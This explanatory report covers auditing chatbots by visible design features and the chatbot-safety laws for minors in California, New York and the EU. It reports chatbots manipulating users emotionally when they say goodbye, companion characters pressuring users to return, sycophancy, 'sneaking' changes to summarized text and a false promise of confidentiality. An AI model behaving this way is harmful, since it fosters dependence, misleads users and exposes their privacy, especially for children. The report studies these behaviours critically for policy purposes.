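# Auditing AI chatbots by the design features users can see

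## What can be seen from outside a chatbot product

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language using a large language model, a statistical model trained on very large amounts of text. Auditing a chatbot by its visible design features means judging it by things that a user or an outside tester can check without the company's help, such as whether it remembers earlier conversations, whether it sends notifications, what character it presents and how it orders its suggestions. Lawmakers and regulators have begun to write rules about such features. Because harm to users is hard to measure, these easily checked features serve as a stand-in for it.

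ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, is a good product to audit from the outside. In an afternoon, a tester with an ordinary account could find the memory controls in the personalization settings. They could mention in one conversation that they are vegetarian, ask for dinner ideas in a new one, then switch memory off and try again. *Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, lists these controls and notes that they vary by plan, region and platform, so a tester in another country may find different ones. The notification settings offer push messages and email separately. With a second account linked as a teenager's, the tester could see the parental controls and their defaults; OpenAI lists the sensitive-content filter as on by default. A tester who connected a bank account might find a weekly finance update that they never set up, which OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* confirms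 can happen.

The tester would still be unable to see a good deal. OpenAI says that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may not include everything it can draw on, and that the list of sources under a personalized reply may not show every factor that shaped it. Even with memory switched off, ChatGPT still makes some limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. The tester also couldn't learn why ChatGPT named one brand of running shoe ahead of another, what OpenAI rewarded during training, or how the product treats someone who has talked to it every night for a year.

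### Three layers

Outsiders can check some parts of a chatbot product more easily than others. A *design feature* is something the company chose that a user or outside tester can check, such as a setting, a default or a notification. *Model behaviour* is what the chatbot says across many conversations. Outsiders can sample it but can't look it up on a settings page. *Model internals* are the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the activations (the values the model computes as it produces an answer), the training data and the training objectives. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can inspect those.

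Some features do not fit neatly into one layer. The system prompt, for example, is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. It is a product choice written in plain text, much like a setting, but users do not normally see it. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models. When a company does not, outsiders have to guess the instructions from the chatbot's answers.

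Sampling a chatbot's replies takes more work than reading a setting, especially when the behaviour is rare. If a chatbot gives a harmful kind of reply in 1 conversation out of 100, a tester who holds 20 independent conversations has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99^20) of seeing it at least once, and needs about 300 to raise that chance to 95 percent. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used samples of a similar size to study how companion chatbots, which can meet social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, respond to a goodbye. The apps' settings would not have shown this. A GPT model played the user, and after the companion had replied four times, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and kept the response. They collected 200 responses from each of six apps and coded all 1,200 by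 hand for emotional manipulation.

### From buttons to generated text

The idea that a product's design can itself be the problem comes from research on websites. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term *dark pattern* for design choices that trick visitors into doing things they would not otherwise do. A familiar example is a cookie notice that takes one click to accept but several steps to refuse. The term is now used more broadly for any design choice that substantially impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, and researchers have applied it to online shops, games and social networks.

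*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of five popular companion apps, adopts a definition by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer under which a dark pattern benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whether or not the designer intended it to. Leaving out intent matters a great deal for chatbots, because the offending sentence may be one the model generated and no person wrote.

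One example of the older kind is a pop-up that ChatGPT may show after a long session, suggesting a break. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, points out that the option to keep chatting is a large black button, while the way out is small text reading "This was helpful". Anyone can take a screenshot of that. When Rauh and colleagues told the companion app Nomi that they were about to unsubscribe and delete it, the character replied "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them. Here the pressure is in the wording, and the same message might get a different answer the next day.

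Researchers have extended the categories of dark patterns to cover language models. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models, takes three categories from earlier dark-pattern work and adds three new ones. The six include sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and "sneaking", where a model changes the meaning of a text that the user only asked it to summarize or rephrase. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) adds models that raise intimate topics unprompted.

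It is harder to establish why a chatbot produces such text than why a button is black. Joshi and colleagues, whose taxonomy lists 37 patterns, say the text can be influenced by the training data, the fine-tuning objectives, the system prompt, the safety guardrails and the user's own words. They note that a company can try to remove a pattern and fail. They still hold companies responsible, because platforms differ in the patterns they exhibit, which suggests that design choices often underlie them.

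Across the five apps, Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of a character presented as if it were human, for example with feelings or a past. They placed 67 in the interface and 84 in text or other content that the model generated, and could not tell for the other 20. A checklist limited to screens and settings would have missed about half. "Visible" features therefore have to include those a tester can find only by sampling the model's output, as well as those shown in the interface.

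### Memory

Regulators care about these features because people suspect them of causing harm. The main suspected harms are emotional dependence (relying on a chatbot for emotional support so much that it harms the user or displaces other relationships), overuse (spending more time than the user meant to), false beliefs, loss of privacy and loss of money. Persistent memory, the reuse of information from earlier conversations in later ones, is linked to several of these harms.

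The language model itself remembers nothing between conversations. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls such models "stateless": once the model has produced its output, the interaction is gone. The app around the model supplies the memory, in roughly four steps:

1. Extraction: software picks out what to keep from a conversation, such as the user's diet or a sister's name.
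2. Storage: the app saves this as text, often along with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the passage.
3. Retrieval: when the user writes again, software compares the new message with the stored embeddings and selects the closest matches.
4. Insertion: the app adds the matching text to the prompt, where the model reads it together with the user's message.

OpenAI has changed the first of these steps considerably. According to *Dreaming*, the company's announcement of its 2026 memory system, ChatGPT's original memory of April 2024 saved items only during a conversation and mostly on a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on past chats without the user asking, and since June 2026 a more capable version has maintained a running synthesis. It can revise "You're going to Singapore in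 July" to the past tense once the trip is over. The change made memory harder to audit, because the old system kept a list that users could read item by item, while the new one shows a summary that leaves things out. Some users can still switch back to the list.

An outsider can check whether a chatbot has memory, whether it is on by default and whether the switch works. Testers usually give the chatbot a distinctive fact and see whether the fact comes up later. If it does, the app has kept it, but its absence shows little, because the app may have stored the fact without retrieving it. Deletion is even harder to confirm. OpenAI states that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Zweifel-Keegan adds that a developer may also store the hidden intermediate steps of a conversation, including personal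 details the software retrieved.

A chatbot that remembers and adapts to its users raises an obvious worry about privacy and a less obvious one about emotional dependence. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. One said that when her companion brought up a small detail from days before, she felt it had "genuinely remembered" her. Another grew fonder of her companion as the app adapted to her. These are recollections from a small group recruited for having had such relationships, so they suggest how dependence might develop but cannot show how common it is.

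*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that remembering the individual user is critical for a companion product but optional for a tool. General assistants now have this kind of memory too, so it doesn't reliably distinguish companions. Five of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their relationships with general assistants (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, or Claude and Gemini).

### Notifications

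Some notifications follow a schedule that the user sets. In ChatGPT a user can ask for a reminder, a daily briefing or an alert when a parcel arrives, and free accounts can have three such tasks active at once. The user chooses the occasion for the message, though the model may write it. In other cases software also chooses the subject. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* describes a feature that researched topics overnight, using past chats, memory and feedback, and presented the results each morning. OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026 and moved its daily updates into scheduled tasks, citing among other things "strong engagement" with tasks.

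Regulators are concerned about retention prompts, which are notifications or messages meant to bring a user back or keep the user from leaving. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants travelled to see her boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was "with a person and not me right now". Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, another companion app, sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and that turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also gave users in-app currency for enabling notifications.

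Messages that try to bring users back to an app are the easiest of the four features to audit. A tester can count the messages, time them, copy the wording and record how many taps it takes to stop them. Rauh and colleagues left each app alone for 4 hours and then for 25, and recorded the messages that arrived. They could not observe what determines when an app sends a message, or whether the company had tested several wordings and kept the one that brought the most people back. The suspected harms are overuse and, where the message is written in a companion's voice, emotional dependence.

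### Persona

A persona is the name, character, tone and claims about itself with which a chatbot is presented. To build one, companies train the model to have a general manner, adjust it with the system prompt, and add a name, a face and perhaps a voice in the interface. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025) collects examples from the large providers. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4 told the model to skip flattery and never open by praising the question. Google let subscribers write their own characters, such as an upbeat running coach, and Meta introduced 28 characters with backstories in 2023. On Character.AI, characters may be based on real or fictional people or invented by the user, and each has its own personality and background, according to Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh Government guide for families.

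The static parts of a chatbot product are simple to document. Paradot's profiles give characters a job and a home city, and Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. To document claims a chatbot makes in conversation, testers need to sample its replies. When Joshi and colleagues told Meta's assistant that they had a secret, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although company staff may be able to read chat logs. A tester can record that promise but can't tell from outside whether it came from the system prompt, training or chance. A short test will also miss any change in the character over months of use, a limit Rauh and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

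Persona is the feature people most often suspect of causing emotional dependence. It may also give users false beliefs about what the chatbot is and how far to trust it. The Meta example shows how a false belief can lead to a loss of privacy.

### Ranking

Chatbot products rank the characters on the opening screen, the products or web sources named in an answer, and the follow-ups shown at the end of a reply. Broadly, software gathers candidates, scores them and shows the top few. In a generated answer, the model may simply name one product before another without a separate score. Ranking is *opaque* when the user is not told the rules.

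Companies disclose more about how some chatbot features choose content than others. OpenAI listed the signals Pulse uses to choose topics, including memories, thumbs up or down, connected apps and news trends, but not how much each one counted. Joshi and colleagues found less information about ChatGPT's shopping suggestions. A user could not tell whether a product appeared because of their own stored preferences, general search results, an affiliate deal or commercial incentives built into the system. Rauh and colleagues had the same problem with companion apps. They could report that Linky and HiWaifu put sexualized content on the first screen whether or not the user had looked for it, but they could not explain why.

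Outsiders can compare what a chatbot gives different users. In a test-account audit, researchers pose as users with controlled profiles and record what each one gets. If the results differ, the difference in profiles is probably the reason. Memory complicates the comparison because ChatGPT may use remembered details to formulate its web searches, so two accounts that ask the same question may not send the same query. Even when the comparison is clean, researchers see only the effect of a rule, not the rule itself or any payment behind it.

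The relevant harms are financial loss, false beliefs and, where the ranking favours whatever holds attention, overuse. The financial risk has become more direct. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) describe a wallet, introduced gradually from November 2026, that lets the company's personal agents pay at checkout with a card the user has stored. When an agent can both choose a product and pay for it, the user has fewer chances to notice a skewed recommendation.

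### The question for the evidence

Each of these features also appears in products that few people would call dangerous. Memory can make a companion chatbot seem devoted, but it also saves a photographer from listing the same equipment twice. The presence of a feature therefore doesn't establish much by itself. Regulators need to know whether users of products with a given feature suffer more of a particular harm than they would without it, and whether the difference is large and consistent enough to justify a rule about the feature. They also need to know whether the link still holds once companies learn what is on the checklist, since a company could give up push notifications and still have a chatbot that pleads with users when they say goodbye.

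## The laws that regulate chatbot features by name

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, contains little about product design. Since January 2026, it has required operators, the companies that offer the chatbots, to disclose that a chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human, and to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill that came next, describes these duties and a 2025 bill, AB 1064. That bill would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging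 self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use.

Enforcing AB 1064 would have required judging what a chatbot might do to a child. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, relies much more on features, and a regulator could check compliance with a good part of it by using a chatbot on a phone and timing what it does.

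### California's defaults for children

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, protects users under 18, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. The statute, which appears in full in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a legislative tracker's page on the bill, requires these default settings on a child's account:

- Persistent memory is off.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
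- Chatting with all of the operator's companion chatbots adds up to no more than two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, and only after linking an account to the child's. Parents can lift all four, so California has not banned memory or notifications for children. Operators must promote the parental controls with reminders and tutorials, and may not use dark patterns on the screens for these controls. By January 2028, they must also have tested those screens on samples of children and parents to see whether people can find and use the safety features.

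The law covers more than companion apps. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide to the statute, note that the definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do. A general assistant probably qualifies if it can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs when prompted. Because the definition includes the ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, a company could argue that the whole law, including its rules on flattery and romance, does not apply to a chatbot that has no memory for any user.

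Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. On phones and computers, another California law requires the operating system to ask for the user's age at setup and pass an age bracket to apps. For chatbots in a web browser, Eichen and Leong expect operators to need stronger evidence, such as an age estimate from a facial image, because the draft rules reject a user's own statement of their age. An operator that keeps children out avoids most of the remaining duties. The age bracket sent to apps should also help auditors, who could set up a phone as a 14-year-old's and see how an app responds.

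SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027. As written, it deletes SB 243's rules for known minors that day, but the replacement rules don't start until July. For those six months, California operators appear to have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break.

### How the memory rule changed

The June 25 version of the bill, which the committee analysed in July, had a much stricter rule on memory. It defined persistent conversational memory as the "use of information or analysis from prior conversations or interactions" in later ones, along with user inputs and interaction logs. It required an "ephemeral mode" by default, in which the operator had to permanently delete a child's conversation history, logs and personal input within 48 hours. A parent had to consent before the chatbot could remember anything.

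The final text drops the deletion rule. It defines memory as the "incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations", so a company may keep a child's chats on its servers as long as the chatbot doesn't use them in later conversations. Separate provisions forbid selling the child's personal information and limit its other uses. The new rule is easier for outsiders to test, since they can't confirm deletion, but it protects the child's privacy less.

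The word "analysis" is also gone, which could matter for products such as ChatGPT, whose memory now consists largely of a running synthesis of past chats. A company might now argue that a profile inferred from conversations is distinct from the conversations themselves, which the June wording did not allow. The argument seems weak, since the profile plainly incorporates the conversations.

Most of the loosening is in the exceptions. The definition of memory no longer includes the use of information necessary to ensure the child's safety, identify the user, enable the user's preferences or maintain device configuration. The exception for preferences is the hardest to limit. Suppose a 13-year-old asks a chatbot to be gentler with her because her parents are divorcing. Only her wish for a gentler tone is a preference, but software that saves her sentence also saves the fact of the divorce. The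 statute allows only what is "necessary", but a tester who sees the chatbot being gentle the next day cannot tell how much it saved.

The law makes further exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. Past conversations that they can reopen do not count as memory unless the company uses them to build a durable profile. The law also forbids giving these users memory by default unless the operator has effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations about risky topics. This seems to let operators leave memory on for older teenagers if the guardrails are good enough, which is hard to reconcile with the general rule that memory is off for every child. People outside the company can't easily judge whether the guardrails are effective.

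A planted-fact test therefore still works under the final law, but it proves less. If a chatbot recalls a sister's name that a 13-year-old's test account mentioned the day before, and no parent has changed the settings, the operator will struggle to find an exception that fits. Recalling a preference for short answers, however, is probably not a violation.

The rule on notifications, by contrast, became easier to check. The June bill would have banned them only at certain times, which the trade association TechNet listed as midnight to 6 a.m. and, on school days, 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. The final law requires them to be off by default at all hours, so a tester no longer needs to know a child's school calendar.

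### What a chatbot may say to a child

SB 1119 also lists 14 kinds of speech that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. Several are obvious dangers, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual content. Others concern the chatbot's persona. It should not claim to be conscious or capable of emotion, express romantic interest, claim a special understanding of the child, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flatter the child excessively. It also should not discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return frequently, a rule that should also cover pleas to stay when a child says goodbye.

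"Reasonable measures" is a less strict standard than the one for defaults. An operator breaks the rule on defaults if notifications are on when they should be off. But an operator whose chatbot tells one child that it loves them may still have taken reasonable measures, and an outsider would need many conversations to argue otherwise.

The flattery rule shows how hard it is to write speech rules that others can check. The June bill prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses and defined sycophancy partly by whether its primary purpose or effect was to optimize engagement. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the definition subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead. The final version covers praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". Testers no longer have to work out why a chatbot flatters, but they still have to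 decide how much praise a school essay, for example, deserves, and they may well disagree.

### What the auditors examine

The independent audits in SB 1119 mostly examine paperwork. They assess internal controls, which are the policies, processes and systems a company uses to comply. The auditor must have access to the necessary documentation, including records of how the company tested its safeguards, and must report whether the company has set up suitable policies and followed them. The statute does not require the auditor to talk to the chatbot. Such an audit could find that a company never tested its safeguards against flattery, which no outsider could learn, but it could also miss that the chatbot flatters users.

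The first audits are due by January 1, 2029, 18 months after the defaults begin. Later products must be audited before launch, and all audits repeat every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably covers many of the smaller companion apps. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general receives a more detailed summary and can request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on the outcome of another bill, AB 1405, but these terms are in both. The June bill had required annual audits and a way for qualified researchers to study anonymized audit data. Both requirements were removed, so researchers will still have to rely mainly on their own tests.

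### New York regulates the output

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press story. The bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), prohibits 12 "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. Although the bill calls them features, nine of the 12 describe the model's outputs. These include suggesting that the chatbot is human or has emotions, implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, offering personal opinions, asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and engaging in "flattery or sycophancy" of any degree.

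New York's version is stricter than California's in several ways. A feature counts as unsafe if it produces such output "at any point" in an interaction, and the text makes no allowance for reasonable measures. Parents cannot opt their children in. The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, except customer-service bots, research and technical tools that cannot talk about anything else, and systems for internal business use. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

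The bill bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental or physical health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" if it learned that information more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session. In a later session, for example, it may use the fact that a student is working on fractions, but not the fact that fractions make the student cry. The bill sets no default for push notifications and no time limit, though these would be among the easiest features for a tester to check.

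### The European proposal and other laws

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. It will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text. Article 14 applies to AI companions and to general chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). By default, they could not reuse information from a minor's earlier interactions unless safety required it. They would have to assess risks before release and, unless they are small companies, keep monitoring afterwards. A chatbot inside a social network or game could not start automatically or occupy a prominent place.

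The proposal would ban social media accounts for most children under 13 but sets no such limit for chatbots. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) notes that parents would instead use parental tools to enable and control chatbot access, and asks what evidence supports treating the two differently.

Providers can comply with the memory clause of Article 14 by turning off the feature it names. The article's other central clause names a harm, dependency, so providers have to predict which designs will cause it. Roeingh observes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that Article 14 does not expressly address model training, where much of a chatbot's agreeable manner comes from.

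Earlier US state laws mostly dealt with disclosure and crisis response. According to Eichen and Leong, many protect minors only once the operator knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Colorado's 2026 law goes further and requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. The distinction between companions and assistants also seems to be fading. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services concludes in its *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) that the distinction is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design features, whatever the product's label.

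### How an outsider could check each rule

An auditor can verify some of these rules just by looking at the product. Others require a sample of conversations, and some require records that the company holds.

| | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B | EU proposal, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looking at the product** | Default switches for memory and notifications; session and daily limits; parental controls; published safety policy | Choice of age-check methods | Parental tools; automatic start or prominent placement in another app; ease of opting out |
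| **Sampling conversations** | The 14 kinds of speech; whether memory is really off; crisis referrals | The listed outputs; use of personal information after 12 hours | Simulated relationships; reuse of earlier interactions |
| **Company records** | Risk assessments; whether safeguards were reasonable; sale and use of children's data | Whether engagement takes priority over safety guardrails | Risk assessments; monitoring after release |

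California has the most rules that a tester can check by looking, and New York has very few. Memory belongs in more than one row because the switch is visible, but only conversations can show whether it works, and only records can show what the company stored. Europe's dependency clause doesn't fit well in any row, because sampling could show that a chatbot acts like a girlfriend, but only a study of users could show whether this is *likely* to make them dependent.

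### Why lawmakers chose these features

Lawmakers gave different reasons for regulating different features. Roeingh cites a recital of the EU proposal warning that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. The most specific argument for limiting long sessions comes from a bill in the U.S. Congress, which says that extended conversations degrade the model's safeguards, making minors more likely to receive harmful replies. SB 1119 addresses the same concern by calling for guardrails against the "degradation" of safety measures, and it mentions limits on multiturn conversations.

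The California committee supports the speech rules by arguing that companies tune models on human feedback, that people tend to reward agreement, and that users then trust a flattering chatbot more and come back to it. The committee also cites a letter from 42 state attorneys general that calls sycophantic and delusional outputs dark patterns. In Europe, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* that chatbots should no longer play the role of "human friends" to minors.

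The deaths of young users probably influenced legislators more than any of this. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the New York sponsor Alex Bores says the state must act to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT. The California analysis summarizes Raine's case and several others. The summaries describe what chatbots said, often over months, and none identifies a notification or a memory setting as the cause. These cases support rules about crisis response and harmful speech much better than rules about default settings.

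### Can memory protect a child?

Roeingh gives the most serious objection to switching memory off. A child might tell a chatbot about having suicidal thoughts one evening, then write something the next day that sounds harmless on its own. A chatbot that has no memory of the first conversation would miss the danger.

California and the EU proposal address this with safety exceptions. Such an exception is feasible, since ChatGPT already has one for users who switch memory off. But it requires a company to keep what the child said about suicide, at least for a while, and to let software decide when it is relevant. California's guardrails for older teenagers add a further complication, because they are meant to stop memory from recalling or extending talk on high-risk topics, which surely include suicide. An operator could probably satisfy both provisions by using the earlier disclosure to trigger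 a crisis referral without resuming the conversation.

The memory clause in New York's bill has no safety exception. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that mentions a crisis line on Tuesday because of what a child disclosed on Monday is using an unsafe feature. As written, the clause excludes the information that matters most in an emergency, though the attorney general can write rules to carry out the law and may be able to soften this.

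Roeingh's case is hypothetical, and how often memory would help is unknown. Testers could send the same ambiguous message from two child accounts, one of which had disclosed suicidal thoughts the day before, and compare the replies. With enough repetitions, this would show whether a safety exception has any effect in practice.

### Parents, tutors and fixed limits

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, argues that policy should start with parents. Because families differ in what they allow and children differ in what they need, ITIF thinks good parental controls work better than bans or sweeping restrictions. California's defaults partly meet this objection because parents can change them. Galissaire doubts that parents can take on so much responsibility. In a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged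 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents, 40 percent of the 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' estimates put the figure at 26 percent. Only 32 percent of parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with it. These results are a decent argument for strict defaults, which protect a child even when the parent does nothing.

Industry groups object more to the detail. TechNet told the California committee that fixed time limits and notification rules impose one design on very diverse products, including general assistants that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. It would rather rely on each company's risk assessment. The point about schoolwork is fair, because the two-hour limit treats chemistry revision the same as romantic role-play. But a risk assessment is a company document, so relying on it would replace a rule that anyone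 can check with one that almost nobody can. The industry's complaints also conflict, since the Chamber of Commerce coalition wanted the vague sycophancy standard to be more specific.

The complaint has more force in New York. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), a memo opposing a May version of the bill, argued that it would cover educational tools and effectively ban minors from using them. The final list still covers a maths tutor that calls itself "your tutor" or tells a struggling student that her proof is brilliant. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A company that is unsure whether its chatbot complies may find it cheaper to turn minors away.

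TechNet also complained that California was replacing SB 243 before anyone knew whether it worked. The legislature had no record of results to consult, and operators' first annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention under SB 243 are not due until July 1, 2027, the day the new defaults begin.

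## When a visible feature can stand in for harm

A checklist of design features works like a medical screening test. A doctor may start with a quick blood test when a suspected disease is slow or expensive to confirm, and a regulator who suspects that a chatbot harms its users can start with the checklist. Medicine has standard measures of how good a screening test is, and they apply to the checklist with little change.

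*From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a paper on diagnostic tests, defines sensitivity as the probability that a patient who has the disease tests positive. For a checklist, *sensitivity* is the share of harmful products that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless products that it leaves unflagged. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged products that are harmful, and it is the number a regulator most needs when deciding what to do about a flag.

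### A worked example

In a hypothetical market of 200 chatbot products, 20 seriously harm users. A regulator uses a checklist with a single item, such as whether push notifications are on by default. The checklist flags 16 of the 20 harmful products, so its sensitivity is 80 percent. It also flags 54 of the 180 harmless ones, so its specificity is 70 percent. Only 16 of the 70 flagged products are harmful, so its positive predictive value is 23 percent.

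Most of the flags are wrong because harmful products are rare, and 30 percent of the many harmless products is more than 80 percent of the few harmful ones. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to evaluating medical tests, describes a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. If half the people tested have the condition, 82 percent of the positive results are right, but if 5 percent have it, only 19 percent are. Chatbot laws could run into the same problem. A checklist that works tolerably well on companion apps would be wrong more often when it flags general assistants, if a smaller share of those are harmful.

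Even so, a flag that is right 23 percent of the time can be useful. If the regulator has enough staff to investigate 70 products, choosing them at random would turn up about 7 harmful ones, while following the flags would turn up 16. The 54 false alarms would take some staff time. They would do more harm if the regulator banned the feature, because those harmless products would lose something their users may have liked.

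Now suppose the regulator announces penalties for products that have the feature. Of the 16 harmful products with the feature, 12 drop it but keep the behaviour that hurts people. Thirty of the 54 harmless products drop it too.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful products flagged (sensitivity) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Harmless products left unflagged (specificity) | 126 of 180 (70%) | 156 of 180 (87%) |
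| Flags that are right (positive predictive value) | 16 of 70 (23%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Unflagged products that are harmful | 4 of 130 (3%) | 16 of 172 (9%) |
| Harmful products on the market | 20 | 20 |

The market has as many harmful products as before, and they are harder to find. The chance that a product with no flag is harmful has risen from 3 percent to 9 percent, almost the same as for a product picked at random. Yet an official who counted flags would report a 60 percent improvement. The checklist's overall accuracy also rises, from 142 correct results out of 200 to 160, because it now passes more of the harmless products.

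Companies can read the checklist and change their products. Medical tests mostly don't have this problem. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as essentially stable properties of a test, which is reasonable because a tumour doesn't change its chemistry when a hospital starts testing for it.

The example assumes that the notifications did not cause the harm. If they had caused it, 8 harmful products would remain instead of 20 after the 12 companies dropped them. Whether a rule about a feature protects anyone therefore depends heavily on why the feature and the harm occur together.

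### Causes, shared causes and coincidences

Sometimes the feature causes the harm. A companion app might send a lonely user a message at 2 a.m. saying it misses him, and he might stay up talking to it until morning. If he would otherwise have slept, turning off the notifications would help him.

In other cases the feature and the harm share a cause. Suppose a company earns more the longer people stay in its app, so it sends a lot of notifications and trains its model to be clingy. The clinginess makes users dependent, but apps with many notifications will still have more dependent users, because the same business model leads to both notifications and clinginess. If a regulator makes the company turn off notifications, the business model and the clingy chatbot remain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when developers optimize language models against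 an imperfect score, describes a similar problem. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

A feature can also accompany harm by chance. If inspectors compare dozens of traits and only 20 products are harmful, some trait, such as a purple icon, is likely to be more common among the harmful ones by luck. Banning purple icons would protect nobody, and looking for them would not help inspectors for long, because next year's harmful products could have icons of any colour.

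A shared cause, by contrast, gives inspectors a good reason to expect the link to last. In *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Fleming and Powers (2012) give an example from HIV. Pregnant women with low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies, because the amount of virus in the mother's blood affects both the count and the risk. A drug that raised the count late in pregnancy would leave the virus in place and would not protect the baby. Fleming and Powers accept that correlation is enough for diagnosis and prognosis, such as identifying which patients are in danger, but not for judging whether a treatment works.

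By the same reasoning, a regulator who suspects that the feature and the harm share a cause should probably leave the feature legal and use it to decide which companies to investigate. A ban would remove the clue, since every company would then turn notifications off, including the ones that most want to keep people talking. Even without a ban, companies may drop the feature to avoid an investigation, which could make it less useful as a clue.

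Real features will often fit more than one of these descriptions. Memory, for example, might make users more dependent and also be more common in products whose makers pursue engagement in other ways. Removing it would then help, but by less than a simple comparison of products with and without memory would suggest. To separate the two effects, researchers need to change the feature while keeping the rest of the product the same.

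### What happened in medicine

Drug researchers have faced a version of this problem for decades. Counting deaths or strokes takes years, so they often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. For chatbots, the law corresponds to the treatment, the feature to the surrogate, and harm to the deaths or strokes.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measure counts as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, lists the conditions that researchers use in practice:

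1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining significant effect on the true outcome.

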